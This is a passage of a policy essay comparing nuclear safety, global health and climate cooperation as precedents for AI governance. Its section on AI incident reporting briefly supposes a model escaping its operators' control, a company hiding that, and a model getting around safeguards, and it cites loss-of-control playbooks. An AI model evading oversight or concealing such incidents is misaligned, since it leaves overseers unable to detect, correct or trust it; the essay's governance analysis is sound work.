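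Upgrading old reactors was the expensive part of the proposal. European regulators had long required such upgrades, and electricity companies there could afford them because most were regulated monopolies that could pass on the cost. American plant owners sold power in more competitive markets, and American regulators preferred cheaper measures. Opponents said that many old plants would have to close because modern equipment was too expensive or would not fit. Reactor manufacturers also lobbied, since a rule that favored one way of containing molten fuel could help a competitor. One European diplomat told Reuters that for opponents it was "a matter of national sovereignty" (Reuters, in elEconomista, *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*).

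The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, according to diplomats cited in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). American officials argued that ratification would take years and distract from getting countries to take full part in the reviews, and critics of the amendment pointed out that American companies had already spent billions of dollars on safety since Fukushima. These are reasonable objections. Hibbs noted at the time that a 2005 amendment to another nuclear treaty had still not entered into force ten years later. But the head of the Swiss regulator thought many countries simply feared the cost of refitting old plants.

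In February 2015 the conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. Its text, in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), applies the strict objective to new plants. For existing plants it calls for regular assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, which left governments the right to weigh safety against cost. The European Union had written a similar objective into binding law in 2014. Its members already accepted a common court and common rules, so they had much less sovereignty left to defend on the subject.

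### Who closed the dangerous reactors, and who paid

Western governments considered two Soviet reactor designs, the RBMK and the VVER-440/230, too dangerous to run for long. The VVER-440/230 was an early model with weak emergency cooling and no full containment building to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Engineers could make both designs safer, but could not bring either up to Western standards at a reasonable cost.

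| Reactors | What happened | Money and pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Greifswald 1–4, East Germany | Closed in 1990 | German reunification brought West German safety rules |
| Chernobyl 1–3, Ukraine | Closed in 1996, 1991 and 2000 | 1995 agreement with the G7 and the EU, about $2.3 billion, mostly loans |
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | Closed in 2002 (two) and 2006 (two) | Condition of joining the EU, about €1.2 billion |
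| Ignalina 1–2, Lithuania | Closed in 2004 and 2009 | Condition of joining the EU, about €1.8 billion |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | Two reactors closed in 2006 and 2008 | Condition of joining the EU, about €0.8 billion |
| Metsamor 2, Armenia | Closed in 1989, restarted in 1995, still running | Armenia turned down EU money to close it |
| RBMKs in Russia | Refitted; the four oldest closed between 2018 and 2024 | Mostly Russian money; the reactors had reached the end of extended lives |

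Money alone did little to get reactors closed. In 1993 the G7 countries and other donors set up a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development that paid for urgent repairs in return for promises to close reactors. Bulgaria received about €24 million that year and promised to close its oldest reactors once it had other sources of power, which Western governments expected by the late 1990s, but it was still running them at the end of the decade. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia accepted firm closure dates only after the EU made closure a condition of membership.

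Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria gave up a lot by closing their reactors. Ignalina produced more than 70% of Lithuania's electricity, and after closing it the country had to import most of what it used. In a 2008 referendum, about nine in ten voters wanted to keep the plant open longer, but turnout was too low to make the result binding. When Russian gas stopped flowing through Ukraine in January 2009, Slovakia decided to restart a reactor it had closed days earlier, then dropped the plan when the gas returned. The EU paid the three countries about €3.8 billion up to 2020, mainly to dismantle the plants and replace some of the lost power. Describing the reactors as an engineering problem helped officials agree on which ones to close, but the countries closed them because they wanted to join a rich bloc whose members refused to admit them otherwise.

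Ukraine had no offer of EU membership and bargained harder. In 1995 it agreed to close Chernobyl by 2000 and wanted Western loans to finish two newer reactors in return. It closed the last unit on December 15, 2000, then rejected the lenders' terms and completed the new reactors mostly with its own money. Armenia closed its plant after the 1988 earthquake raised fears about its safety. Within a few years, war and blockade left homes with only a few hours of electricity a day, so the government restarted one reactor.

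Frightened voters forced some of the largest sacrifices. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the government closed all its plants by 1990. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 because of Fukushima and the last three in 2023. These decisions were arguably unwise, since fossil fuels replaced much of the power and the German reactors were far safer than an RBMK. But people in both countries were answering the question that Blix said the experts in Vienna had not considered.

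### Why it was easier in 1986

Governments meeting in Vienna in 1986 already knew that nuclear accidents were dangerous, because radioactive rain had fallen on much of Europe that spring. The meeting's low-key language followed that alarm and could not have replaced it. But a disaster does not guarantee an agreement. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, compared Chernobyl with cases such as ozone depletion and Covid-19, and found that warning events more often led to international agreements where suitable conditions, including institutions, were already in place. One such institution, the IAEA, was almost 30 years old in 1986. It also existed when Fukushima gave another serious warning, but a binding rule for old reactors would have cost the leading nuclear powers far more than a promise to report accidents.

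Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West. Two weeks after the notification convention, he and Ronald Reagan met in Reykjavik and nearly agreed to abolish whole classes of nuclear weapons. The closures of the 1990s happened after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when its former allies were poor and wanted to join Western institutions. The United States and China are in a very different position because neither is failing and neither needs the other's permission to join international institutions.

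Governments kept their weapons programs out of the safety cooperation that followed Chernobyl, although some of the reactors most like the RBMK were military. The United States shut down its N Reactor, a graphite-moderated plutonium producer in Washington State, for a safety review after Chernobyl and never restarted it, since the country already had more plutonium than it needed. Russia ran three plutonium reactors until 2008 and 2010 because they also heated two cities. It closed them after the United States paid for most of the replacement heating plants in order to stop the production of bomb material. The safety conventions could not have required Russia to close them.

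### The war around Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Europe's largest, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and each side has since accused the other of endangering it (Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026)). The plant generates no electricity but needs power to keep its fuel cool. On November 25, 2026, it lost all outside power for the 28th time in the war and relied on emergency generators (World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026)). The IAEA arranged a ninth local ceasefire, starting on December 5, so that crews could repair the line. By then the plant had received its first diesel delivery since March (Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026)).

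Russian and Ukrainian forces have observed nine ceasefires so that electricians could work, which is a real achievement for technical diplomacy. But fighting resumed each time, and the agreements on civil safety gave the IAEA no means of protecting a plant from an army. The agency's board held an urgent session in January 2026 on Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid, but it could not make a decision that would bind Russia, as Insurance Journal's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Discusses Risks to Ukraine’s Nuclear Safety After Russian Strikes* (2026) noted. In February 2025 a drone had also damaged the shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor, and a statement quoted in SigmaLive's *Reaffirmed commitment to Chernobyl safety 40 years after disaster* (2026) blames Russia.

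The peer reviews have continued despite a dispute over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. In its national report for 2026, Russia claimed that the plant was now under Russian jurisdiction. European governments and their allies condemned the claim in a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (EEAS, 2026), and listed ten articles of the convention that Russia was preventing Ukraine from meeting. Ukraine could not inspect its own plant. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked delegates to take geopolitical questions elsewhere and concentrate on technical matters.

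The members agreed on a final report despite what the French regulator calls opposing positions on Ukraine in ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*. They wrote that one member had lost control of an installation "as a result of armed conflict", without naming the member or the attacker. A footnote mentions that some states disagreed about the plant. The reviews continue and engineers still answer each other's questions. This cooperation has some value, but it comes with an official record that doesn't identify who is responsible for the greatest current danger to a nuclear plant.

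### Incident reports and severity scales for AI

Writers on AI have drawn heavily on this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons and arms control. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology developed by private companies, that it is hard for outsiders to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which methods will not work for AI.

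The IAEA's work on weapons is easy to confuse with its work on reactor safety. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the agency inspects sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council. Those powers are meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and governments granted them because they feared their enemies would build bombs. For reactor safety, the agency relies mostly on voluntary standards and peer review. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh combine the two roles when they recommend the IAEA as a model of inspection and assistance in nuclear safety. An "IAEA for AI" with inspectors would need governments to feel something like the fear that led to the weapons rules, while one based on safety cooperation would probably be limited to reading governments' reports and asking questions about them.

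The most practical lesson AI developers can take from nuclear safety is to report small failures before they become large ones. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a 2025 paper, uses the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example. American plants must report events that could have disabled a backup cooling system, even if the system worked and was not needed. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to report that its monitoring of a model had failed for a day, even if the model did no harm. The paper presents AI as a national security threat, so it evidently treats safety routines as compatible with a security framing.

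Current AI laws mostly apply only after harm occurs. Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, becomes a reportable incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. A thief would probably cause that harm somewhere the developer couldn't see. The nuclear notification convention is stricter, since a release that may cross a border is enough to require notification.

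Experts also disagree on what to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares definitions of an incident, one of which includes near misses that hurt nobody. Another covers only events that become public, which would leave out anything a company kept secret. Nuclear regulators have an easier task because a leak of radioactive material is the same thing in every country.

The same difficulty affects severity scales. For the largest releases, officials using INES can estimate how much radioactivity has escaped and compare it with a published figure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ranks scenarios in which people lose control of AI by how badly they affect people and how hard they would be to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels, starting with Level 0 for normal operation. Both could help officials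 talk to each other, but no instrument measures loss of control. Gomez and colleagues tested a set of criteria on ten incidents and found that mass-produced sexual deepfakes scored only 3 out of 5 in several categories, because no category captured the harm as a whole.

After Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl, the Soviet government had to explain itself. If a Chinese or American company hid a model's escape from its operators' control, other countries could not detect it, because there would be no fallout. IAPS's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* suggests that an agreement to exchange reports of AI incidents may be more politically feasible than it seems, and the two governments have since agreed to open a channel. That channel will depend on voluntary honesty far more than the nuclear convention does.

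AI companies also have less reason to help each other than power companies did. A Japanese utility lost no customers when it told a Spanish one about a faulty valve. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and describing how a model got around its safeguards could reveal how the developer had trained it. They still have some common interest, as the utilities did after Chernobyl, because one disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. Their governments are even less likely to let foreign reviewers in. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Governments could also let foreign reviewers into power reactors while keeping their warheads secret, but an advanced AI model can do civilian and military work on the same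 computers.

The reactor closures are the hardest part of the precedent to repeat. Lithuania could replace Ignalina's electricity with imports, and closing the plant gave no rival a military advantage. A country that stopped developing its most capable AI would have no similar substitute to buy, and its competitors would continue developing theirs. Lithuania also wanted EU membership more than it wanted to keep the plant, and nobody has yet found a comparable incentive to offer the United States or China.

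## Global health: when a public-health issue became a security issue

Nuclear safety cooperation lasted partly because governments excluded their weapons from it. Some writers on AI prefer public health as a model because health officials are used to unintended dangers that cross borders and can't be measured exactly. But governments have treated diseases as security issues several times since 2000, while doctors and diplomats continued to discuss them as health issues.

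### What writers on AI hope to borrow

A count of AI incidents is a poor measure of risk. If newspapers report twice as many chatbot failures as last year, chatbots may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may have become more interested. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that epidemiologists have long worked with figures this poor. They correct for late reports and for the number of people exposed, then decide which phase an epidemic has reached. The paper proposes six phases for AI harms, from no known cases through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". A newly appeared harm would call for monitoring, and a spreading one might call for mandatory reporting or audits.

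Abraham and colleagues tried this on self-driving cars and deepfakes. California makes companies report every collision and the miles their cars drive, so the researchers could calculate a collision rate. Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so the researchers estimated the number from how many programmers had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They concluded that no statistical model could identify the phase by itself and that experts would have to declare it. Such declarations can have large effects. After the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, described deepfake fraud as "a default business model" in a blog post, *The Guardian* reported within days that a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale.

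Other proposals cover prevention and early warning. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends looking for precursors of harm across many users instead of cataloging accidents afterwards. Gomez and colleagues draw on World Health Organization (WHO) rules that oblige states to report even a single case of certain diseases. Under their proposal, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control would call for international coordination before anyone was hurt. An essay in *Noema* proposes a global AI observatory with a standard incident database, intended to reduce miscommunication and arms races. The observatory would collect information as the WHO does, but would not declare emergencies.

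*AI Governance* (2024), by public health scholars, recommends harm reduction, the approach behind giving clean needles to people who inject drugs. Because AI laws go out of date quickly, it suggests starting with voluntary standards and tying them to legal incentives later. The advice is practical, but harm reduction takes the risky activity as given, so it offers no reason for a company to stop developing a more capable model.

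### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000 the UN Security Council, which normally deals with wars, met to discuss AIDS in Africa, with US Vice President Al Gore presiding. In July it adopted Resolution 1308, which warned that the pandemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". Doctors and activists had spent well over a decade asking for money to fight AIDS, and many hoped this language would persuade presidents and finance ministers to provide it.

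Stefan Elbe, a scholar of international relations, analyzed this choice in 2006 using securitization theory. He accepted that security language could bring attention and money. But it could also move the response away from patients' groups and other civil society organizations and toward armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. If AIDS matters because it weakens states, a government also has a reason to treat its soldiers and officials first. Most of the practical requests in Resolution 1308 concerned peacekeepers, who were to receive training and voluntary testing.

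Elbe also worried that donors who pay out of national interest could stop when that interest changes, even if patients' needs have not. Another worry was that governments describing HIV as an overwhelming threat would make it harder for activists to persuade people that someone with the virus could lead an ordinary life, which they had spent years doing. Elbe thought the theory could not settle whether to use security language, but that people who knew about these dangers could reduce some of them.

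Uganda's experience supports the other side. In 1986 Fidel Castro told President Yoweri Museveni that 18 of 60 Ugandan officers sent to Cuba for training had tested positive for HIV. Museveni had just won power through a guerrilla war and depended on the army. He soon started one of Africa's earliest and frankest prevention campaigns, aimed at the whole population.

The evidence on whether security language increased AIDS funding is mixed. Spending on AIDS in poorer countries rose from about $1.6 billion in 2001 to about $10 billion in 2007, which fits the claim that it did. But the price of the main drugs fell from more than $10,000 per patient per year to a few hundred dollars in the same period, which made treating patients in poor countries look affordable. Activists and American evangelical Christians also campaigned for treatment. When President George W. Bush proposed the largest program,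 PEPFAR, with $15 billion over five years, he called it "a work of mercy". Security language may have helped, but nobody can say how much of the increase it caused.

Officials had warned that AIDS would deplete African armies and bring down governments. But later researchers found that soldiers often had infection rates no higher than civilians of the same age, and no African government fell because of AIDS. Wæver described how speakers who declare a threat to survival lose authority if the threat does not appear, and advocates who had relied on these warnings were in that position.

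### Why governments hide outbreaks

In November 2002 people in southern China began to fall ill with SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. The Chinese government did not tell the WHO until the following February, shortly before travelers carried the disease abroad. In 2005 governments responded by rewriting the International Health Regulations, the treaty on the spread of disease.

Under the revised rules, health officials who learn of an unusual outbreak have 48 hours to assess it. They ask whether its effects are serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two is yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours. Smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus and new types of human influenza always require a report. The WHO's director-general consults an expert committee and decides whether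 to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The declaration draws attention and comes with non-binding recommendations on matters such as border screening.

A government that reports an outbreak often suffers for it immediately. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days Britain, the United States and the European Union had restricted flights from southern Africa, although the variant was already in Europe. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing.

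Suppose the next government finds a small cluster of cases and thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will grow and become public. Reporting the cluster would bring certain travel bans, while keeping quiet would bring a one in ten chance of the bans plus any extra damage caused by the delay. The government can therefore expect less harm from keeping quiet, unless the extra damage would be more than nine times as bad as the bans. It also has little reason to count the harm that the delay would do to other countries.

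The Regulations try to change both parts of this calculation. A state that restricts traffic more than the WHO recommends must give its scientific reasons. This rule is meant to make bans rarer, but the WHO cannot penalize states that ignore it. The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources and ask a government to confirm them, which makes it harder to hide an outbreak. Even WHO officials can hesitate, as they did over Ebola in West Africa, where they declared an emergency only in August 2014, more than four months after laboratories had identified the virus. Some of them had worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies, according to internal emails later published by the Associated Press.

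### Indonesia keeps its viruses

Since 1952, laboratories around the world had sent influenza viruses to a WHO network, which used them to track the disease and prepare vaccines. Late in 2006 Indonesia, which had suffered more than most countries from the deadly H5N1 strain of bird flu, stopped sending samples. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008), the government was reacting to an Australian company that had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Others had applied for patents on modified H5N1 samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia objected that poor countries were giving away viruses and could not afford the resulting products.

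Both sides appealed to international law. Indonesia cited the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over their own genetic resources so that foreign companies cannot simply take them. Fidler finds this argument strained because the convention protects plants and animals that people want to conserve, and everyone wanted to eradicate H5N1. The United States replied that the new health regulations required countries to share samples without preconditions, but the regulations require states to share "public health information", which arguably does not include virus samples.

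The dispute soon went beyond health law. Indonesia's health minister suggested that the United States could use the samples to make biological weapons, and the government threatened an American naval medical laboratory in Jakarta, which later closed. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* describes Western fears of giving in to "viral blackmail" and notes that Indonesia's stand against foreign powers was partly meant for an audience at home. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* warned that threatened countries might take the matter to the Security Council.

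Withholding the viruses worked, at least in part. In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Companies that receive viruses from the network sign contracts promising the WHO part of their production in a pandemic, typically about a tenth, either donated or sold at an affordable price. Manufacturers also pay about $28 million a year toward the system. In *One world, one health*, a discussion among scientists, Horby credits Indonesia's refusal with forcing people to think about fair sharing. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to the next two major outbreaks.

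### Ebola and Covid-19

On September 18, 2014, the Security Council declared that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". More than 130 countries sponsored the resolution, a record at the time. The United States sent about 3,000 troops to Liberia, and Britain sent soldiers to Sierra Leone. Even Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity usually wary of armies, had asked for military teams because the civilian response was so weak. People had hoped for this kind of attention in 2000. The Council also called on states to lift their travel bans, yet a few weeks later Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries.

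A military response had already done harm in Liberia. In August 2014 soldiers and police sealed off West Point, a crowded district of Monrovia, and fired on residents who tried to leave. A 15-year-old boy died of his wounds. The government lifted the quarantine after ten days. It had treated the residents as a danger to the rest of the city, much as Elbe had feared would happen to people with HIV.

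The Security Council responded much more slowly to Covid-19, although the disease was a far larger danger than Ebola. It adopted no resolution until July 1, 2020, more than three months after the WHO called the disease a pandemic, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the WHO. By then President Trump was accusing the WHO of serving Beijing. Covid-19 had become part of the rivalry between the two countries, and health officials could not undo that. The Council had been able to unite over Ebola because no great power blamed another for it.

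The emergency approach also produced the greatest success of the pandemic, the rapid development of vaccines. The US Defense Department helped run Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and Americans received the first doses within a year of the outbreak. But governments that had paid for vaccines to protect their own populations kept most of the early supply. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

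### The Pandemic Agreement and the American exit

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, to handle the next pandemic better. Participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a fifth of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But the members left the hardest part, the rules for sharing pathogens and the resulting products, to an annex, and the agreement cannot take effect without that annex. They missed their May 2026 deadline for it and extended the deadline by a year. After a ninth round of talks in November, negotiators reported substantial progress but no deal, and planned more meetings for January, February and March 2027, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

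Indonesia's argument continues in the pandemic annex talks. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two competing plans. The African countries want each country to keep its samples and raw data and to give companies access only after they sign binding contracts. The European Union wants to build on existing laboratories and databases, with looser conditions for early research, because it fears that heavy obligations would slow scientists down or lead companies to bypass the system. In *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), Algeria's delegate rejects a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience", and Indonesia's says that no country wants to depend on charity.

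The United States left the WHO on January 22, 2026. It had paid an average of about $111 million in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions a year, according to HHS's *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. Officials blamed the WHO's handling of a pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan, China" and its failure to resist political influence, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). The WHO had used the language of health throughout, but its largest donor still treated it as compromised by a rival.

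The United States now negotiates health deals country by country. Thirty-five countries had signed by September 2026, while Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia had refused, mainly over American demands for sensitive health data (Cullinan, *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*, 2026). The deals require governments to notify the United States of an outbreak within one day. They are also meant to give American companies pathogen data before their competitors get it (Institute for Security Studies, *Trump's African health strategy falters*). Zimbabwe abandoned a $367 million agreement in February (Semafor, *Africa health chief says 'huge concerns' over data security in US deals*, 2026). Its spokesman objected that the country would supply "the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no guarantee of any resulting vaccine (Health Policy Watch, *Zambia and Zimbabwe back away from prescriptive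 US health deals*).

These deals give Elbe's warning about national interest more support than it had in 2006. The Congo and Guinea signed agreements favorable to American mining interests alongside their health agreements. Washington refused further aid to South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country, mainly because of disputes over South Africa's racial policies and its court case against Israel. Still, PEPFAR continued for more than twenty years under presidents of both parties, and its troubles came from a change of government in Washington. The Security Council's language in 2000 can hardly be the main cause of those troubles.

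Countries have made few sacrifices for each other through health cooperation. Vaccine manufacturers agreed to give up part of their future production and pay a modest annual fee because Indonesia was withholding virus samples they needed. Donors have spent well over $100 billion on AIDS, most of it American money, but they lost no advantage over a rival by doing so. By far the largest sacrifice was the one governments made to protect their own people. In 2020 they closed schools and businesses because leaders could see their own hospitals filling up, and the world economy shrank by about 3%. It is hard to find a government that accepted comparable losses mainly to protect foreigners. South Africa may have come closest when it promptly reported Omicron, and other countries punished it with travel bans.

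### What carries over to AI

The dispute over samples would probably recur with AI incident reports. When a hospital or regulator reports how a model failed, it helps the developer repair its product, but people in its country may not be able to afford the improved version. Poorer governments could reasonably ask for something in return, such as cheap access to models or computing power. The influenza network ran for more than fifty years without settling what contributors should receive, so the designers of an AI incident database would benefit from settling this at the start.

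But most governments would have less to bargain with than Indonesia had. When a chatbot harms someone in Jakarta, the conversation is stored on the developer's servers, often in another country. Indonesia would be in a stronger position with models that people run on their own machines, because the evidence would stay in the country. Negotiators on the pathogen annex already face a similar problem, because companies can often obtain a virus's genetic sequence without the virus. Pakistan's delegate argued that the availability of data somewhere does not replace lawful and traceable access.

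The incentive to hide outbreaks carries over almost completely to AI incidents. A company that reports a serious failure risks lawsuits and lost customers, and a government that reports one through the US–China channel gives its rival a new argument for export controls. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and sets deadlines as short as two days for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Washington and Beijing could similarly promise not to use a report as grounds for sanctions. It would still be hard to increase the risk of being caught hiding an incident, because a laboratory that loses control of a model for an afternoon may produce no patients or radioactive fallout for others to detect.

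An emergency system also misses harms that persist without a sudden outbreak. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people each year, but the WHO does not declare an annual emergency over it. Gomez and colleagues found the same gap in AI reporting rules. According to OpenAI's figures, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This pattern has no starting date and no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in such figures, as banks do with fraud losses. This is one of the more useful practices AI regulators could adopt from routine public health, and it does not require them to describe AI harms as an emergency.

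Elbe's concern about who receives protection first also applies to AI. The June 2026 order on frontier models focuses on cyberattacks, so it mainly protects government networks, banks and power companies. It does little for the people in OpenAI's figures or for victims of sexual deepfakes, who matter less to the intelligence agency that selects the models.

The main difference is that governments want AI to become more capable, and each wants its own to be the best, whereas no government wants a more capable influenza virus. Rivals can share flu viruses because they all want to defeat them, and they quarrel mostly over the price of vaccines and treatments. Smallpox, which doctors eradicated in the 1970s, is a closer comparison. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially still hold the virus, although the WHO's members repeatedly set dates for destroying it. *Stretching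 health diplomacy beyond ‘Global’ problem solving* describes how India led developing countries in pressing for a strict time limit on keeping the stocks, while Washington worried that countries such as Iraq and Iran had secret supplies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, India dropped its demand, and Russia and China came to support an indefinite delay. The laboratories can argue, perhaps correctly, that they need the virus to develop vaccines and treatments. An AI company can make a similar argument for keeping a model that it considers too dangerous to release.

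## Climate change: decades of risk management

Climate change, unlike most epidemics, has no end that governments expect to announce. For more than thirty years they have managed it through probability estimates, distant targets and reports to one another. Corry developed the idea of riskification by studying this case. It is also the longest test so far of whether governments will pay to reduce a risk that involves no enemy.

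### Was climate change ever a security issue?

In 2007 governments seemed to be securitizing climate change. The UN Security Council debated it for the first time, a panel of retired American generals and admirals called it a "threat multiplier", and Al Gore and the UN's climate scientists shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Many scholars concluded that climate change had become a security issue, but Corry reviewed their work and disagreed.

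In the Copenhagen School's original scheme, frightening speeches that lead to no exceptional measures are a failed securitizing move. With Corry's distinction, climate politics can instead be read as a different kind of politics with its own aims. Carbon dioxide comes from the power stations, cars and farms of the same societies that it endangers, so there is no outsider to defend against. Governments set out to change their own economies over several decades. In the 1992 UN climate convention, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage, which is precaution in almost exactly Corry's sense. But they added that the measures should be cost-effective, so the trade-offs of normal politics were there from the start.

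Chmutina, Fussey and colleagues, who studied how British policy documents discuss climate change, cite Corry for the view that governments should concentrate on mitigation and not treat climate change solely as a direct threat. Odeyemi (2021), in *Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security*, responds to two common criticisms of Corry's framework, one of which is that the logics of risk and threat overlap, so people may use both. Diplomats from small island states, for example, negotiate over emission targets and also say, accurately, that the sea may destroy their countries.

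The other criticism is that riskification may be counterproductive. Odeyemi answers that Security Council debates on climate did use the language of risk, and takes this as encouragement for advocates to continue. But the debates show only that diplomats adopted the language, not that anybody cut emissions because of it.

*A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, an essay published by E-International Relations, blames security language for slow progress on climate change. It argues that this language made climate change a matter for states pursuing their national interests, and that the issue should return to civil society, where different views compete. This seems to overstate how far securitization went. Most climate negotiation took place under the 1992 convention, with environmental groups and business lobbyists present, and progress was slow there too.

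### Likelihoods, limits and pledges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, reviews climate science every several years. Its authors use "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. Separately, they state their confidence in a finding, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Government delegates then approve the main summary line by line, which makes it awkward for governments to dispute it afterwards.

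In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal". Annual emissions rose by more than a quarter over the same twenty years, so scientific doubt can't have been the main obstacle to cutting them. The IPCC's wording may have weakened the message a little, though. In experiments, David Budescu and colleagues found that readers interpreted its phrases as closer to even odds than it intended.

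The temperature limits in climate policy are negotiated levels of risk. The European Union adopted 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures as its limit in 1996, and most governments accepted it around the Copenhagen summit of 2009. Small island states insisted that 2°C was too high for them, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement governments promised to stay "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts toward 1.5°C. Scientists could say that coral reefs would mostly die at 1.5°C and almost entirely at 2°C, but they couldn't determine scientifically how much reef loss was acceptable in exchange for continued coal mining.

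The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' plans each year with what the temperature limits require. Its current "below 2°C" scenario has a 66% chance of holding peak warming to 1.9°C, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's summary. Even if every government did its part, there would be about a one in three chance of more warming than that, a risk engineers would not accept for a bridge. Better odds would require faster emissions cuts, and governments are not making even the cuts this scenario requires.

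In October 2026 UNEP concluded that the world could no longer hold warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot. It now measures governments against a scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about a 50% chance of success. Under the previous benchmark, emissions in 2035 would have been 25 billion tonnes too high even if countries carried out all their pledges, including those that depend on foreign help. Under the new one the gap is 16 billion tonnes, but much of that apparent improvement comes from changing the benchmark. UNEP had little choice, because the old path had become impossible, but a limit provides a weak safety margin if it is moved when people exceed it.

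Returning to 1.5°C also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, more than eight years of current fossil emissions. Each year, removal methods other than planting trees offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Climate Analytics complained that a separate UNEP study of overshoot, published in September, hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. People who hear that a limit is already lost may conclude that nothing is urgent any more.

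Governments first tried binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which rich countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, after domestic opposition that centered on the exemption of China and India (Carbon Brief, *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, 2026). Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, withdrew in 2011, when its environment minister put the cost of complying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

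Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own pledge, renews it every five years and reports on its progress, with no penalty for missing it. In the last hours of the Paris summit, diplomats changed one "shall" to "should" so that President Obama would not have to ask a hostile Senate for approval. Almost every country joined as a result. But at COP31, the 2026 climate summit in Antalya, governments couldn't agree on guidance for future pledges or on the program meant to speed up emission cuts, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

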